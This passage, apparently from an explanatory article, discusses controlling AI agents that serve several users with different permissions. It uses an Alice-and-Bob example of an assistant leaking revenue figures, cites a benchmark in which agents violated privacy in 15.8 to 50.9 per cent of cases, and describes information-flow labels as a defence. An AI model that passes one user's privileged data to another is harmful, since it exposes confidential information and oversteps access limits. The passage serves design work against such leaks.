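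Both the credential and the ceiling are designed for tasks with one source of authority. Silverlock describes controlling an agent that serves several people with different permissions as an open problem. Suppose Alice and Bob share an assistant in a group chat, but only Alice may see the company's revenue figures. If the assistant summarises a discussion using those figures and Bob asks about it, a full answer leaks them to him. The owner could restrict the assistant to what both are allowed to see, but it would then be less useful to Alice. The same leak can occur if the assistant stores an answer prepared with Alice's authority and later reuses it for Bob. In CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office tasks that Silverlock cites, agents violated privacy in between 15.8 and 50.9 per cent of cases. To prevent such leaks, the system would need to carry labels like those in FIDES through every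 summary and stored answer, and check them against the permissions of the person asking.
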